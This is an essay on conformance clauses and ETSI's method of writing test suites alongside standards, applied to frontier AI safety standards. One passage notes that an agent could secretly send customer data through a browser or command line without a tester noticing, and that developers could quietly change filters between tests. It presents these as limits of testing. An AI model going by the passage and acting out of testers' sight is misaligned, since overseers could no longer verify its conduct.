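# Testable conformance clauses in AI safety standards and the ETSI method of developing tests with the standard

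## What a conformance clause is and why AI safety standards need one

A conformance clause is the part of a technical standard that states what a product, process or organisation must satisfy before anyone may claim that it meets the standard. In telecommunications, such claims are often based on tests. Engineers connect a phone or a piece of network equipment to a test system, run a published set of tests and record a verdict of pass, fail or inconclusive for each one. Governments and companies have begun to write safety requirements for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems built on them. Few of these requirements come with such a test.

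Much of the telecommunications practice comes from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), a not-for-profit organisation founded in 1988 and recognised by the European Union as a European standards body. ETSI's *About us* reports over 950 member organisations in more than 60 countries and more than 60,000 standards. Its work now covers subjects from mobile networks to cybersecurity and AI. According to ETSI's *Writing World Class Standards*, the institute normally publishes test specifications for each base standard (the document that states the requirements), and its committees should decide as early as possible in the drafting whether to write them.

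### What a standard requires

ETSI (2026) uses a definition of a standard from the international bodies ISO and IEC. A standard is a document that gives rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use. Its drafters must have reached consensus on it, and a recognised body must have approved it. Under EU law, compliance is voluntary by default, but a buyer can require it in a contract and a regulator can make it a condition for entering a market.

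Each numbered statement in a standard is a provision, and its verb shows how binding it is. "Shall" marks a requirement, which allows no deviation. "Should" marks a recommendation, which suppliers ought to follow unless they have a strong reason not to. "May" gives permission. ETSI bans "must" except in quotations, and reserves "will" for the behaviour of equipment that the standard does not cover. In an example from ETSI's drafting rules, when timer T3 runs out, the terminal shall send the network a TIMEOUT message and shall start a second timer, T4. The network will reply with an acknowledgement, and the terminal shall then stop T4. The verbs show that the terminal has to meet the standard and that the standard does not cover the network.

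### What the clause adds

A long standard can contain requirements for several kinds of product, and a supplier needs to know which apply to its own. OASIS (2017), a consortium that publishes software specifications, has required numbered conformance clauses in each specification since June 2007. Under its guidelines, each clause names a single target, the kind of thing that may claim conformance, and refers to the passages the target must satisfy. In one example, a server conforms if it follows the common definitions in the first section and the server definitions in the second, while a client must follow the first and third sections. A company that makes only clients can ignore the second section, and its customers know what the claim covers. W3C, which writes standards for the web, uses the term in a similar sense. ETSI defines a requirement as a criterion that anyone claiming compliance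 must fulfil. It achieves a similar result to conformance clauses by having the supplier declare its product's features in a questionnaire called the implementation conformance statement.

The quality of a conformance clause depends on the provisions under it. OASIS wants wording that lets a reader ask a yes-or-no question about the product and answer it. ETSI wants every requirement to be testable at least in principle, even if the test would cost too much to run. Its guide gives the example of a requirement that equipment respond "immediately" to a service request. A tester can observe the response but can't tell how late is too late. If the requirement says "within 30ms" instead, the tester can check it by timing the response.

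Requirements on people and organisations are harder to test. OASIS uses the example of a programme that must give "high priority and adequate resources" to stakeholder engagement. An auditor cannot judge whether the programme complies until someone defines who counts as a stakeholder, what high priority means and how much is adequate.

### Testing and assessment

Conformance testing and conformity assessment sound alike but differ a good deal in scope. In conformance testing, engineers run tests on one implementation to see how far it meets the individual requirements of a standard. The thing on the bench, and the exact thing to which the verdict applies, is the system under test. ETSI's *Conformance Testing* describes a demanding set-up: a dedicated test system has full control of the system under test and can observe everything it sends, through standardised interfaces that a normal user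 cannot usually reach. With that much control a tester can send invalid messages as well as correct ones. (Interoperability testing is a separate exercise, in which engineers connect several products to see whether they work together.)

Electropedia, the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, defines conformity assessment as any demonstration that a product, process, system, person or body fulfils specified requirements. Methods include testing, inspection and certification. BSI, the British standards body, calls an assessment first-party if the supplier does it, second-party if the customer does it, and third-party if an independent outsider does it.

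An auditor can assess conformity by checking a developer's staff training records to confirm that its engineers took a security course. This can be appropriate if the standard requires the course, but it provides no information about what the developer's model does. If all of a standard's requirements concern procedure, a developer can receive a certificate for a model that nobody has tested. Readers of a conformance claim about AI therefore need to know whether the evidence for it concerns the developer's procedures or the model's behavior.

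### A protocol and a learned model

ETSI's account of conformance testing is written for protocols, which are sets of rules by which machines exchange messages. The specification fixes the reply to each message, and programmers write code to produce that reply. To test the terminal with the two timers, a tester plays the part of the network, lets T3 run out and watches for the TIMEOUT message. The specification defined this response before anyone built the terminal. Intermittent faults aside, a terminal that responds correctly once should do so again under the same conditions.

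A large language model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the model's errors on large amounts of data. The trained model can respond to questions its developers never thought of. The developers may have general rules for how it ought to behave, but they have no document that lists the correct answer to each question.

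The outputs can also differ from run to run because of sampling. A language model produces text in small pieces, and at each step it computes a probability for every candidate piece. Software then draws one at random according to those probabilities, so the same question can get a refusal the first time and an answer the second. Developers can set the software to always take the most likely piece, which removes most of the variation, but AI products seldom use that setting. If a model gives dangerous instructions in one attempt out of 200, a tester who asks 20 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing them.

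The system under test is also harder to define. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), the institute's security standard for AI, defines a system prompt as predefined instructions that guide a model's behaviour, such as its tone or rules. A company can rewrite that text in a minute and change how the model behaves without changing its weights. An agent is a model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a command line, to carry out a task over many steps with little supervision. Safeguards are measures that developers build into a model or put around it to prevent harm, including training it to refuse some requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, monitoring, and limiting who has access. Changing any of these, for example by switching off a filter, can change behaviour, so the system under test has to be the model together with its settings, instructions,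 tools and safeguards.

The contrast is only partial. Besides protocols, ETSI writes standards for physical characteristics such as voltage and for management practices such as how an authority issues digital certificates. AI products also contain plenty of ordinary software, like the code that checks passwords or limits how many requests a customer can send, and engineers can test this software much as they would test a terminal.

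### Where the requirements are now

ETSI adopted its AI security standard, EN 304 223, on 8 December 2025 and gave national standards bodies until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary set of commitments that a provider can use to show that it meets the EU AI Act. The European Commission could enforce the underlying rules from 2 August 2026, according to the timetable in the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Company safety frameworks are developers' own policies for testing their models for severe risks and responding to what they find. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve of them in December 2025 in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The laws include the AI Act, which the European Parliament and Council amended in July 2026 through the *Digital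 Omnibus on AI* (2026), and California's Senate Bill 53, which has been in force since January 2026 and requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it.

The wording of these documents has begun to matter in practice. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reported in November that the European Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. A month earlier, the Commission had published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a study on how to interpret a single commitment in the Code. Commitment 8 covers who inside a provider is responsible for managing systemic risk, the Code's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. The study interprets the commitment using the ordinary meaning of the text, the surrounding law and the purpose of the rules, and offers a detailed checklist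 for the measure most in need of clarification.

Another measure under the same commitment requires providers to give the responsible people appropriate resources: staff, money, information and computing power. It doesn't specify how much of each is appropriate. In 2017, OASIS used nearly the same phrase as an example of a requirement that an auditor cannot judge without further definitions. To write a conformance clause and the provisions to support it, the drafters would have had to supply those definitions or admit that they had none.

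Some developers would rather wait before fixing anything so firmly. Microsoft, in a passage that METR quotes, prefers qualitative thresholds for dangerous capabilities because they leave room for flexibility while understanding of frontier risks is still developing. ETSI has some sympathy with this in its own rules. Its committees keep requirements for emerging technologies in technical specifications, which they can approve quickly, until the provisions become stable. (The AI security requirements appeared as a technical specification in April 2025 and became a full European Standard eight months later.)

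Still, this is mainly an argument against fixing numbers too early, and a weaker reason to leave words undefined. Where an ETSI standard lets suppliers state their own value, the drafters must specify how to measure and state it. A safety standard could let each developer set a threshold under the same rule.

As of December 2026, no standards body appears to have published a safety standard for frontier AI with its own test suite. ETSI's EN 304 223 comes closest, but it covers the security of AI systems in general and has no conformance section. For evaluation, it refers readers to a companion specification, TS 104 216, but lists it as a reference that is not required for conformance. Wired-Gov reported in January 2026 that ETSI was still developing TS 104 216.

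Other work is at the stage of methods and plans. In the same month ETSI (2026) announced a methodology for automated, continuing conformity assessment of AI systems that change after release. According to ETSI's *MTS AI Working Group*, the group plans to use AI to automate conformance testing, and the systems to be assessed include general-purpose models. Telecompaper's *ETSI to explore 3GPP-inspired AI standards partnership with Japanese, South Korean peers* reports that ETSI has signed a letter of intent with Japanese and South Korean standards bodies to explore an alliance for AI specifications modelled on 3GPP, the partnership behind mobile network standards.

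A committee writing the missing test suite could start from ETSI's existing practice. Numbering every requirement and wording it for a yes-or-no answer would work for almost any system. But it is much easier to have full control of the system under test, and a specification that defines the correct reply, when engineers have built the system to a written protocol. The committee would therefore need to work out which parts of ETSI's practice carry over to a learned model and which depend on the system being a protocol.

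## How ETSI builds a test suite alongside a standard

Most ETSI conformance tests follow a method from ISO/IEC 9646, a multi-part international standard. The first part, *Conformance testing methodology and framework* (1994), covers products that claim to implement Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), an early family of computer network standards. ETSI adapted the method for European telecommunications in ETS 300 406, *Protocol and profile conformance testing specifications* (1995). It also published a shorter, friendlier handbook for its committees, *Interoperability Best Practices*.

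Several of the handbook's examples come from GeoNetworking, a protocol that routes packets (short blocks of data) between vehicles and roadside equipment by radio, using their geographical positions. One of its functions, GeoUnicast, sends a packet to a single station and is simple enough to follow from a clause in the standard to a test verdict.

### Objectives and requirements

A committee starts with objectives, which describe in broad terms what the system should be able to do. In ETSI's example, a computer that uses IPsec, a protocol for encrypting internet traffic, should be able to send data to another such computer without revealing it to a third party. An ETSI standard has no set place for objectives, but ETSI recommends that committees write them down and check each one against four criteria. An objective is realistic if it makes no unjustifiable demand on the system. Letting all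 users of a secure system see each other's passwords would fail this test. An objective is achievable if current or emerging technology can meet it at a reasonable cost, measurable if someone can see its effect on the system, directly or indirectly, and relevant if it relates directly to the system's expected functions. To check measurability properly, the committee has to think about evidence before it writes any requirements.

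The committee then works out functional requirements, which describe the main functions that would achieve the objectives, generally from the user's perspective. One such requirement might be that an implementation shall authenticate a user by username and password. Members can't derive these requirements automatically, so they ask what behaviour each objective needs. If they consider some behaviour essential but can't connect it to an objective, they look for the objective they missed. They leave out anything unlikely to affect the product's interfaces, services or protocols.

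Optional requirements help members reach consensus, but ETSI warns that each one makes two products less likely to work together. If the committee can't avoid an option, it should state when the option applies. In ETSI's example, a product may put its IP address in an error message if the error is "onward connection unavailable", and shall leave it out of all other error messages.

The committee writes the detailed requirements last, breaking each functional requirement into single elements of behaviour that an engineer can build into a product and test at a communications interface. Each element has a stimulus, the event that triggers the behaviour, and a response, what the product must then do. Many also have a precondition, which must hold before the requirement applies. One of ETSI's GeoNetworking examples concerns a location service request, a packet that a station broadcasts to locate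 another station. If a unit supports routing (the precondition) and receives such a request (the stimulus), it shall check whether the packet is a duplicate (the response).

A response should be visible from outside the unit, and this one isn't quite, because the check happens inside. The GeoNetworking base standard, ETSI's *EN 302 636-4-1* (2020), specifies an effect that a tester can observe. If a request for the unit's own position is a duplicate, the unit shall discard it and skip the remaining steps, including sending a reply. A tester can therefore send the same request twice and count the replies.

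### The catalogue and the two questionnaires

Several documents separate these requirements from a running test. The table lists them in order.

| Document | Who writes it | What the next step takes from it |
|---|---|---|
| Base standard | Technical committee | Detailed requirements and their clause numbers |
| Requirements catalogue | Test writers | One list of everything that might need a test |
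| Implementation conformance statement (ICS) | Committee, or often the test writers; the supplier fills it in | The features to test and the values the supplier has chosen |
| Extra information for testing (IXIT) | Test writers; the supplier fills it in | Addresses, timer values and other settings for the tester |
| Test suite structure and test purposes | Test writers | The starting conditions, events and expected results to program |
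| Abstract test suite | Test writers, in the TTCN-3 language | Source code to compile |
| Executable test suite | Toolmakers or test laboratories | The program that produces the verdicts |

The test writers may belong to the committee. ETSI can also set up a separate group for the job, called a Specialist Task Force.

The catalogue is most useful when the requirements for one technology are scattered across documents from several standards bodies, as they are for internet protocols. ETSI recommends a tree-structured database with a branch for each function. Each entry contains the requirement's text, source clause and unique identifier, and records whether the requirement is mandatory, optional or conditional. Test writers may simplify the wording but not change the substance. The entry also lists the identifiers of the requirement's tests, so readers can find those tests or see that there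 are none. ETSI accepts that some requirements are untestable, and ETS 300 406 includes a separate heading for untestable test purposes among the components of a test specification.

The ICS asks for yes-or-no answers about features and for numbers such as timer values and message lengths, within the ranges that the base standard allows. The current GeoNetworking form is in ETSI's *Conformance test specifications for GeoNetworking; Part 1* (2026). A supplier identifies its product, including version numbers and configuration options, and then works through tables of features, marking each as supported or not. Suppliers have to keep the numbering, names and order of the items. Item 1 in table A.10 covers sending GeoUnicast packets. ETSI also gives the item a fixed label, PICS_GN_GUC_SRC, so that it doesn't have to update every related document when the item numbers change. (The first P stands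 for "protocol".)

The first check is the static conformance review, which takes place on paper. According to ETSI's *Planning for validation and testing in the standards-making process* (1999), the reviewer compares the supplier's answers with the combinations of options that the standard permits. Suppose that any product with feature F1 must also support message M1. If a supplier answers yes to F1 and no to M1, the product described cannot conform, and the laboratory can find this out without running it. ISO/IEC's rules for test laboratories and their clients (1994) place this review before the selection of tests. The dynamic test, in which the laboratory runs test cases on the product, comes afterwards.

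The supplier's answers in the implementation conformance statement (ICS) also determine which tests the laboratory runs. In ETSI's code for the GeoNetworking tests, *LibItsGeoNetworking Pics*, PICS_GN_GUC_SRC is a true-or-false setting for whether a unit sends GeoUnicast packets. If a supplier declares that its unit doesn't send them, the laboratory sets this to false and skips the tests that depend on it. Passing every test that was run therefore covers only what the supplier declared, so a customer needs to read the ICS together with the results.

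A laboratory also needs details that the ICS doesn't contain, such as the address at which the product will respond and how long to wait for a reply. Suppliers give these details in the IXIT. For GeoNetworking, ETSI publishes the IXIT form together with the abstract test suite in *Conformance test specifications for GeoNetworking; Part 3* (2026).

### From a clause to a test purpose

Before writing tests, the test writers decide how to group them. ETSI's *Conformance test specifications for GeoNetworking; Part 2* (2022), which covers the 2020 base standard, arranges its tests in a tree with three main groups for packet formats, protocol operation and buffer capacity. Each group has a branch for every function it covers. Each branch has separate categories for tests that send valid messages, tests that send invalid messages, tests that send well-formed messages that are out of place, and tests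 of timers. A reviewer can use the tree to find gaps, such as a function that has many tests with valid messages but none with invalid ones.

The test writers then write a test purpose for each potential test. It gives the starting conditions, what the test checks and the criteria for the verdict, but not the method, which comes in the next step. A requirement may need several test purposes, and sometimes one test purpose can cover several requirements.

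The base standard's GeoUnicast clause applies when higher-level software in a vehicle's unit asks to send a packet to a particular station. The unit shall create the packet and fill in its header, including the positions of the unit and the destination. The unit takes the destination's position from its location table, a stored list of where other stations are. If the table has no valid position, the unit shall use the location service to find one. Stations also broadcast their positions in short packets called beacons, and a unit that receives a beacon adds the sender to its table.

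The matching test purpose has the identifier TP/GEONW/FDV/GUC/BV-01. The letters stand for GeoNetworking, formatting and data validity, GeoUnicast, and behaviour with valid messages; this is the first test in its category. ETSI lists the four clauses of the base standard that it checks and the ICS answer it depends on, PICS_GN_GUC_SRC. It also specifies one of seven standard layouts of stations, in which a station called ItsNodeB is within radio range of the unit under test. In shortened form, the test purpose runs:

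- with the unit in its initial state, and a beacon from ItsNodeB already received;
- when the higher-level software requests a GeoUnicast packet to ItsNodeB;
- then the unit sends a packet with header type 2 and subtype 0, the position of ItsNodeB as its destination and the unit's own position as its source.

The "with", "when" and "then" parts correspond closely to precondition, stimulus and response. Everything under "then" comes from the base standard, so the test writer does not decide what counts as correct. An earlier version of this test purpose, in the ETSI handbook, requires the destination position to equal the position in the beacon. The tester supplied that beacon and so knows the correct position before the unit sends anything.

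Other test purposes in the set took more ingenuity to design. A tester can't inspect a unit's memory to see whether it has stored the position from a beacon, so the tester sends a beacon from ItsNodeB and then has the software request a packet to that station. The unit passes if it sends the packet without first broadcasting a location service request for ItsNodeB, because such a request would indicate that it hadn't stored the position. Another test checks that a unit discards packets with the wrong protocol version number. The tester first sends a packet with the right number and confirms that the unit accepts it, because otherwise a faulty unit that discarded everything would pass.

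ETSI lets test writers express test purposes in loosely structured prose, a table like the GeoNetworking one, or TPLan, a notation whose syntax software can check. A committee that is short of time can stop once it has written them. According to ETSI's 1999 guide, test purposes are relatively cheap and quick to write, and a committee can cover the whole standard with them and then program tests for only some of them. Nobody can test a product with test purposes alone, but they show how much testing each part of the standard needs.

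### Test cases and verdicts

A test case is a complete program for one test purpose. ETSI writes most of its test cases in TTCN-3, a testing language that it standardised and the International Telecommunication Union has also endorsed. A typical test case first checks the ICS settings to determine whether it should run. A preamble then brings the product into the required starting state. The body sends the stimulus, compares the response with the expected one and sets the verdict, and a postamble returns the product to a stable state, ready for the next test.

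The test suite is abstract, meaning it doesn't depend on particular test equipment. To run it, a laboratory compiles it for its own test platform and adds software adapters, which connect the compiled program to the equipment, and codecs, which convert between the program's data and the bits sent over the link. Laboratories with different equipment can therefore run the same tests.

The verdict depends on where in the test something goes wrong. In the GeoNetworking tests, the verdict is inconclusive if the starting conditions aren't established. For example, if a radio fault stops the beacon from ItsNodeB reaching the unit, the laboratory has learned nothing about how the unit addresses packets and has to try again. Once the conditions are in place, the unit passes if its packet matches the description and fails if, say, the header type is 4. Some tests also have final conditions, such as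 something the unit must not do afterwards, and these count towards the final verdict. Under ETSI's coding rules, the program should write a log entry before it sets a fail or inconclusive verdict, so an engineer can trace the cause.

### When test writing starts, and what it sends back

ETSI recommends alternating between writing the tests and writing the standard while the standard is still being drafted, and using each to correct the other. The right time to start varies by project, but starting before work on the detailed requirements has begun is unlikely to be effective. For example, the username-and-password requirement doesn't specify which message carries the password or how the product should respond to a wrong one. A test writer who started from it would have to invent both, and would probably have to discard the work once the committee made its own choices.

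Committees have another reason to wait before developing tests if the standard is written in a formal notation, a language precise enough for software to execute. ETSI recommended in 1999 that committees validate such a standard first. Automatic tools can search it for deadlocks, in which every part of the system is waiting for another, and for states that the system can never reach.

Most requirements are in ordinary prose, though, and writing tests for them is a way to find errors. ETSI's 1999 guide lists this among the methods for validating a base standard and describes how it might work for a large protocol when the committee has no resources for formal validation. The committee writes a draft, and experts who were not directly involved in writing it review it line by line. Test writers then produce a test suite in TTCN, the predecessor of TTCN-3, and report the specification errors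 they find. The committee corrects the standard, the test writers correct the suite, and after several rounds the experts review both documents again. Problems take less work to fix when the committee finds them early.

Writing tests can catch faults that a review misses. A reviewer who understands what the authors meant can read past an ambiguous sentence without noticing the ambiguity. A test writer has to put one expected result under "then", which is hard when the sentence allows two. In *Validation of standards*, ETSI lists inaccuracies, inconsistencies and ambiguities among the faults that systematic validation finds before publication.

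Writing tests alongside a standard doesn't expose every fault in the text. In step 2 of the GeoUnicast clause in the 2020 base standard, the unit checks whether it has a valid position for the destination. If it has, the instruction is to proceed with step 2, so a unit programmed literally from the text would never get past that step. The clause presumably should say step 3. ETSI had already written GeoUnicast test purposes for an earlier version of the protocol, but the 2020 standard was still published with the error. It may have survived because every sensible programmer reads "step 3" and builds a unit that works and passes the test. Writing and running tests is probably better at exposing faults that lead to different visible behaviour than faults that readers correct without noticing.

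### Checking the test suite

A faulty test can fail a good product or pass a bad one, so the tests need checking too. Experts can review the test purposes for gaps and for tests of functions that the standard never specified. ETSI considers review much less effective for the test code, because only running a program can establish that it works. One inexpensive method is to run the suite against a simulated product that mirrors it. This checks the suite's logic but not its timing. Another inexpensive method is to feed recorded messages from a real product through the suite's codecs. The most convincing check is to connect a real tester to a real implementation.

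ETSI's *Validation of Test Specifications* sets out three levels of validation for TTCN-3 test suites:

| Level | What ETSI requires | Optional extras |
|---|---|---|
| 1, basic | The suite compiles on at least one TTCN-3 tool | Expert review |
| 2, strong | Testers run it on one platform against at least one product, to completion where possible | Simulation against a mirror image; codec checks |
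| 3, rigorous | Testers run it to completion on several platforms against several products and analyse the recorded messages | None listed |

Level 1 doesn't require anyone to have run the tests against a product. Level 2 does, but if the engineers who built that product misread the standard in the same way as the test writers, the tests will pass despite the mistake. Level 3 uses several products, which makes this less likely, at least if different companies built them.

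When a product fails a test, either the product or the test may be at fault. At levels 2 and 3, engineers therefore have to validate the verdicts as well as run the tests, which they do by checking the base standard. If its text supports both readings, the committee has another correction to make.

A published suite comes with a validation report that names the intended validation level, the tools, the test platform and the product, and lists the validated tests. ETSI uses the same three-level scale for base standards, according to *Validating Standards* (2011). ETSI describes the methods for validating both suites and standards in *A Handbook of validation methods* (2012).

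### Plugtests

ETSI also runs events called Plugtests, where engineers from different companies connect their products, often early prototypes, and try to make them work together. The engineers meet on neutral ground or join remotely, and work through a schedule of realistic scenarios in various combinations. When ETSI wrote its handbook, it had organised more than 150 Plugtests for at least 50 technologies, with anywhere from a few participants to many hundreds.

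One GeoNetworking scenario uses three vehicles in a line. The first and third are out of each other's range, but both can reach the second. The first vehicle has information for the third, so it should broadcast a location service request, receive a reply, choose the second vehicle as the next hop and send it the packet, which the second should forward to the third. The engineers check both that the information arrives and the messages exchanged along the way. In a conformance test, the tester would simulate the vehicles other than the one being tested, but here they are real products from other suppliers and may contain errors.

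The instructions for these tests have to suit every product being tested. ETSI advises against a step such as picking up a handset and dialling a number, because a software-only telephone has no handset. The instruction "Initiate a new call" works for any of the telephones. The verdict should answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether the listener can hear and understand the other person's speech.

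When two products fail a test at a Plugtests event, the fault could lie in either product or in network equipment that nobody meant to test, so ETSI wants engineers to investigate each failure before confirming it. Two products can also conform to a standard and still fail to work together, for instance because their makers chose incompatible options. ETSI recommends using conformance and interoperability tests together.

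A Plugtests event lets the committee test the standard as well as the products, using prototypes that companies supply. According to ETSI's *The Validation Cycle* (2011), a standard for a simple protocol may not justify the cost of an event. The events don't certify products. ETSI describes their conformance checking as non-rigorous and mostly leaves the testing of finished products to others.

### What the method assumes

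ETSI's conditions for conformance testing include full control of the system under test and a complete view of what it sends. The system must also have clear boundaries at open interfaces and come from a single supplier, or at least a single product line. Test writers specify the tests as protocol messages, with little regard for what a user would experience.

Control and observation are the most demanding of the conditions, and the GeoNetworking tests depend heavily on both. The tester has to put the unit into its initial state and control which beacons it receives. If a real vehicle drove past during the test and added itself to the location table, the unit might correctly send its packet by a different route. To pass the location table test, the unit must, among other things, not send a location service request. A tester who might have missed a packet could not safely record a pass, though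 seeing such a request would still be enough to record a fail.

Many AI safety requirements are prohibitions, such as a rule that an AI agent shall not send customer data outside a company. A tester who sees only the agent's final answer cannot conclude that it passed, because the agent could have sent the data through a web browser or a command line several steps earlier. Testers may also lack full control of the system. A laboratory that uses a model over the internet can choose the inputs, but the developer could change a filter or the system prompt between two tests without the laboratory noticing.

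ETSI wrote in ETS 300 406 (1995) that the method was in principle applicable outside telecommunications, but it didn't define the limits and made each group that writes tests responsible for deciding which parts apply. The standard doesn't cover tests of physical properties such as analogue signals and electromagnetic compatibility, though ETSI suggested that the ICS, the IXIT, test purposes and the test suite structure might still be useful for them.

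## What building tests early has gained and what it has cost

Most of the evidence for ETSI's approach comes from mobile phones. GSM, the European system behind second-generation mobile networks, came in two main phases, and GPRS later added a service for sending data in packets. *Development & Deployment of TTCN Tests for 3GPP Terminals* (2001), a short paper by ETSI's testing centre, compares the testing of both GSM phases and GPRS. The centre wrote it for 3GPP, which was then developing tests for third-generation phones.

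### GSM and GPRS

The GSM phase 1 tests were written in plain English. ETSI blames this for long delays in producing working test programs for the system simulators, the machines that simulate the network in a test. The delays contributed to the late launch of services. GPRS had no funding for testing, so nobody developed a formal test suite. GPRS phones and networks worked together poorly, ambiguities in the standard took a long time to find and fix, and services again launched late. GSM phase 2 had funding for a test suite in TTCN. ETSI credits that suite with the wide availability of phones that worked with the networks and with a "reasonable" take-up of services.

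This evidence is weak because it covers only three cases, includes no figures for the delays or the failures, and compares projects that differed in more than their tests. GPRS, for example, brought a new kind of service, while phase 2 built on a system that was already running. The testing centre also had an interest in the conclusion, since it was urging 3GPP to pay for teams of test experts, and the paper ends with an offer of the centre's own coordination, expertise and training. No independent study appears to have compared standards that had early test suites with similar standards that didn't.

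Official records support part of the story about phase 1. CEPT's *Type Approval Procedures and Free Circulation for GSM Mobile Stations* (1993), a recommendation from the association of European postal and telecommunications administrations, set up an interim approval so that phones could go on sale when the networks opened. Laboratories tested the phones only for speech, using an interim simulator. Manufacturers had to promise in writing to retrofit or replace any phone that later failed the full tests. Ericsson (1992) announced that its GH172 had received this interim certificate in November 1992, with deliveries in Germany starting the same month. The full tests were evidently not ready in time, but CEPT doesn't say why, so the recommendation can't confirm that plain English caused the delay.

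### The first GSM test suite

There are better figures for phase 2. *Development of an ETSI Standard for Phase-2 GSM/DCS Mobile Terminal Conformance Testing* (Hu, Wattelet and Wang, 1997) describes the first abstract test suite for GSM phones, which ETSI project teams wrote between September 1994 and September 1996 with European Commission funding. The teams built the suite by converting existing English descriptions of tests for signalling, the messages that set up calls and keep track of phones. They identified more than 700 essential requirements and covered them with 324 test cases by combining related test purposes.

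Engineers then ran the suite against ten phones from four sources, and a third party audited the results. Validation and maintenance took more than a year and produced over 250 change requests. Of these, 63% were bug fixes, about one for every two test cases. Another 22% clarified an interface to the test equipment that the teams had specified only informally, and 15% followed changes in the GSM standards. By 1997 six European test houses and more than 20 manufacturers and operators were using the suite, and regulators had adopted part of it to approve phones.

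These numbers show how hard it is to write correct tests, even for experts working from a detailed description. They are weaker evidence about errors in the standard, because Hu and colleagues don't report how many changes to it began with a problem a test writer found. The teams also started late, when prose tests already existed for them to convert. Phase 2 therefore supports funding tests in a formal language, but only indirectly supports writing tests while the standard is still a draft.

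ETSI often develops tests later than it advises. In the presentation *Validation of protocol specifications*, Schmitting (2011), the leader of an ETSI task force, insists that testing must not be "a late add-on". But Genoud (2026) reports in *Testing the conformance of mobile devices implemented based on the 3GPP standards* that 3GPP creates a test project only once the corresponding part of the core standard is complete. For 6G, 3GPP at least requires its groups to design features that it is feasible to write tests for.

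Elsewhere the gap can be much longer. ETSI's *STF 698* (2026), a funding application, says that test specifications often appear several years after the base standard and may cover only part of it. In the meantime, companies have to write their own tests, which is hardest for small ones. ETSI had a reason to stress the problem because it was asking for money to speed up the process, but the admission is still awkward for a body that recommends early testing.

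### Why ETSI pays for test writers

ETSI argued in 2001 that a test suite is a complex piece of software and "almost impossible to produce by committee on a voluntary basis". It made much the same argument in its *Terms of Reference* (2025) for a project to test 5G core networks. The work requires specialists in testing methods, TTCN-3 and dedicated tools, and the committee in charge of the project has no such specialists. Validation also takes more effort than volunteers can be expected to give. ETSI sees a further advantage in having the tests written by people who did not write the protocol, presumably because they must rely on the text alone.

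A committee that needs a test suite therefore asks for a task force. As Schmitting describes the arrangement, ETSI's members propose the experts and its board approves the project. The money comes from ETSI, from the European Commission and the EFTA countries, or from a group of interested members. The experts work for a fixed period under the committee's technical direction, usually in sessions at ETSI's offices in the south of France. In 2011 ETSI was running 15 to 20 of these task forces a year for testing alone.

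Some organisations join ETSI task forces repeatedly. *ETSI STFs / TTFs*, a page by the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, lists those the institute has joined, on subjects from internet protocols to 5G. One of them worked on a documentation scheme for trustworthy AI, so ETSI has already used a task force for AI, though not for a test suite.

The table gives the size of the main projects.

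| Project | Effort or cost | Output | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| First GSM suite, 1994–1996 | Two years, then maintenance | 324 test cases | Hu and colleagues |
| 3GPP phone tests, around 2010 | 16 experts, over 90 person-months a year | 28 suites, over 1,400 test cases | Schmitting |
| 3GPP phone tests, 2026 | 22 experts | Over 30 suites, about 7,000 test cases | Genoud |
| 5G core network tests, four projects, the last ending in 2027 | About €330,000 | Suites for two protocols | ETSI |

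The latest 5G project budgeted €96,600 for staff: €27,600 for the supplier questionnaire and the test purposes, €34,000 for the TTCN-3 code, €10,000 for the codecs and adapters, €18,000 for validation against real equipment, and the rest for management. A committee that stopped at test purposes, as ETSI's 1999 guide allows, would save most of this cost. The project also illustrates the delay in producing tests, since it tests Release 16 of the 3GPP specifications and 3GPP has already frozen Release 19.

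AI may make some of this work cheaper. The ETSI application is for €433,000 and about 620 working days over two years to build tools that extract requirements from a standard and draft test purposes for experts to check. Even if the tools work well, somebody will still have to run the tests on real products, which companies must be willing to supply.

### The failure of OSI

OSI, the family of network standards that the ISO/IEC method was written to test, is a counter-example. It lost to TCP/IP, the protocols of today's internet, despite extensive testing arrangements and government support. Carpenter recalled in *Gateway Issue* (2024), a discussion among networking veterans, that OSI testing in Europe was "a whole industry in itself". The US standards institute NIST drew up a scheme for testing the government's OSI products with ISO's method and accredited laboratories. A federal mandate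 required OSI in computers that government agencies bought after August 1990.

The testing also had problems. A month after the mandate took effect, Tech Monitor reported that NIST was warning that the initial tests might be incomplete or even flawed. Three years earlier, the non-profit responsible for much of the American testing had chosen TCP/IP for its internal network because its computer supplier didn't yet support OSI. One of its researchers acknowledged that this "may look bad", according to History of Computer Communications' *The NBS in Action*.

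However, historians and participants mostly blame other things. Russell (2013), in *The Internet That Wasn't*, describes slow committees with competing interests, which settled a dispute between two incompatible designs by including both as options. Companies had to buy the OSI standards on paper, while TCP/IP was free and the US government had subsidized it for years. Chiappa (2013), in *OSI*, adds that TCP/IP already had more users, which matters a great deal for a network.

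So OSI is poor evidence that conformance testing does harm, but it does show that an elaborate test method can't make a standard succeed if few people want to use it. TCP/IP is more of a challenge to ETSI's view, because it connected the world without formal compliance testing. Dave Crocker, who took part in the same discussion as Carpenter, says that internet engineers relied on informal interoperability tests. He considers formal compliance testing "typically expensive and incomplete".

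This alternative would be harder to use for AI safety. When two network products can't exchange data, their engineers notice and have a reason to fix the problem, but a model that gives one user dangerous instructions can keep working well for everyone else.

### What a pass leaves open

An experiment with OSI software suggests why products built to the same standard can fail to work together. In *Interoperability testing in an Implementation of ISO/OSI Protocols*, Castori, Pleinevaux and colleagues (1995) connected a new factory-network program of about 150,000 lines to five commercial products and recorded 23 problems. Fourteen arose because a product implemented a well-defined part of the standard incorrectly, four because suppliers made different choices that the standard allowed, and five because the standard was unclear.

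A thorough conformance suite could in principle catch the 14 errors. It would have to pass the products in the four cases of permitted choices. ETSI writes tests early in the hope of finding faults like the five unclear passages.

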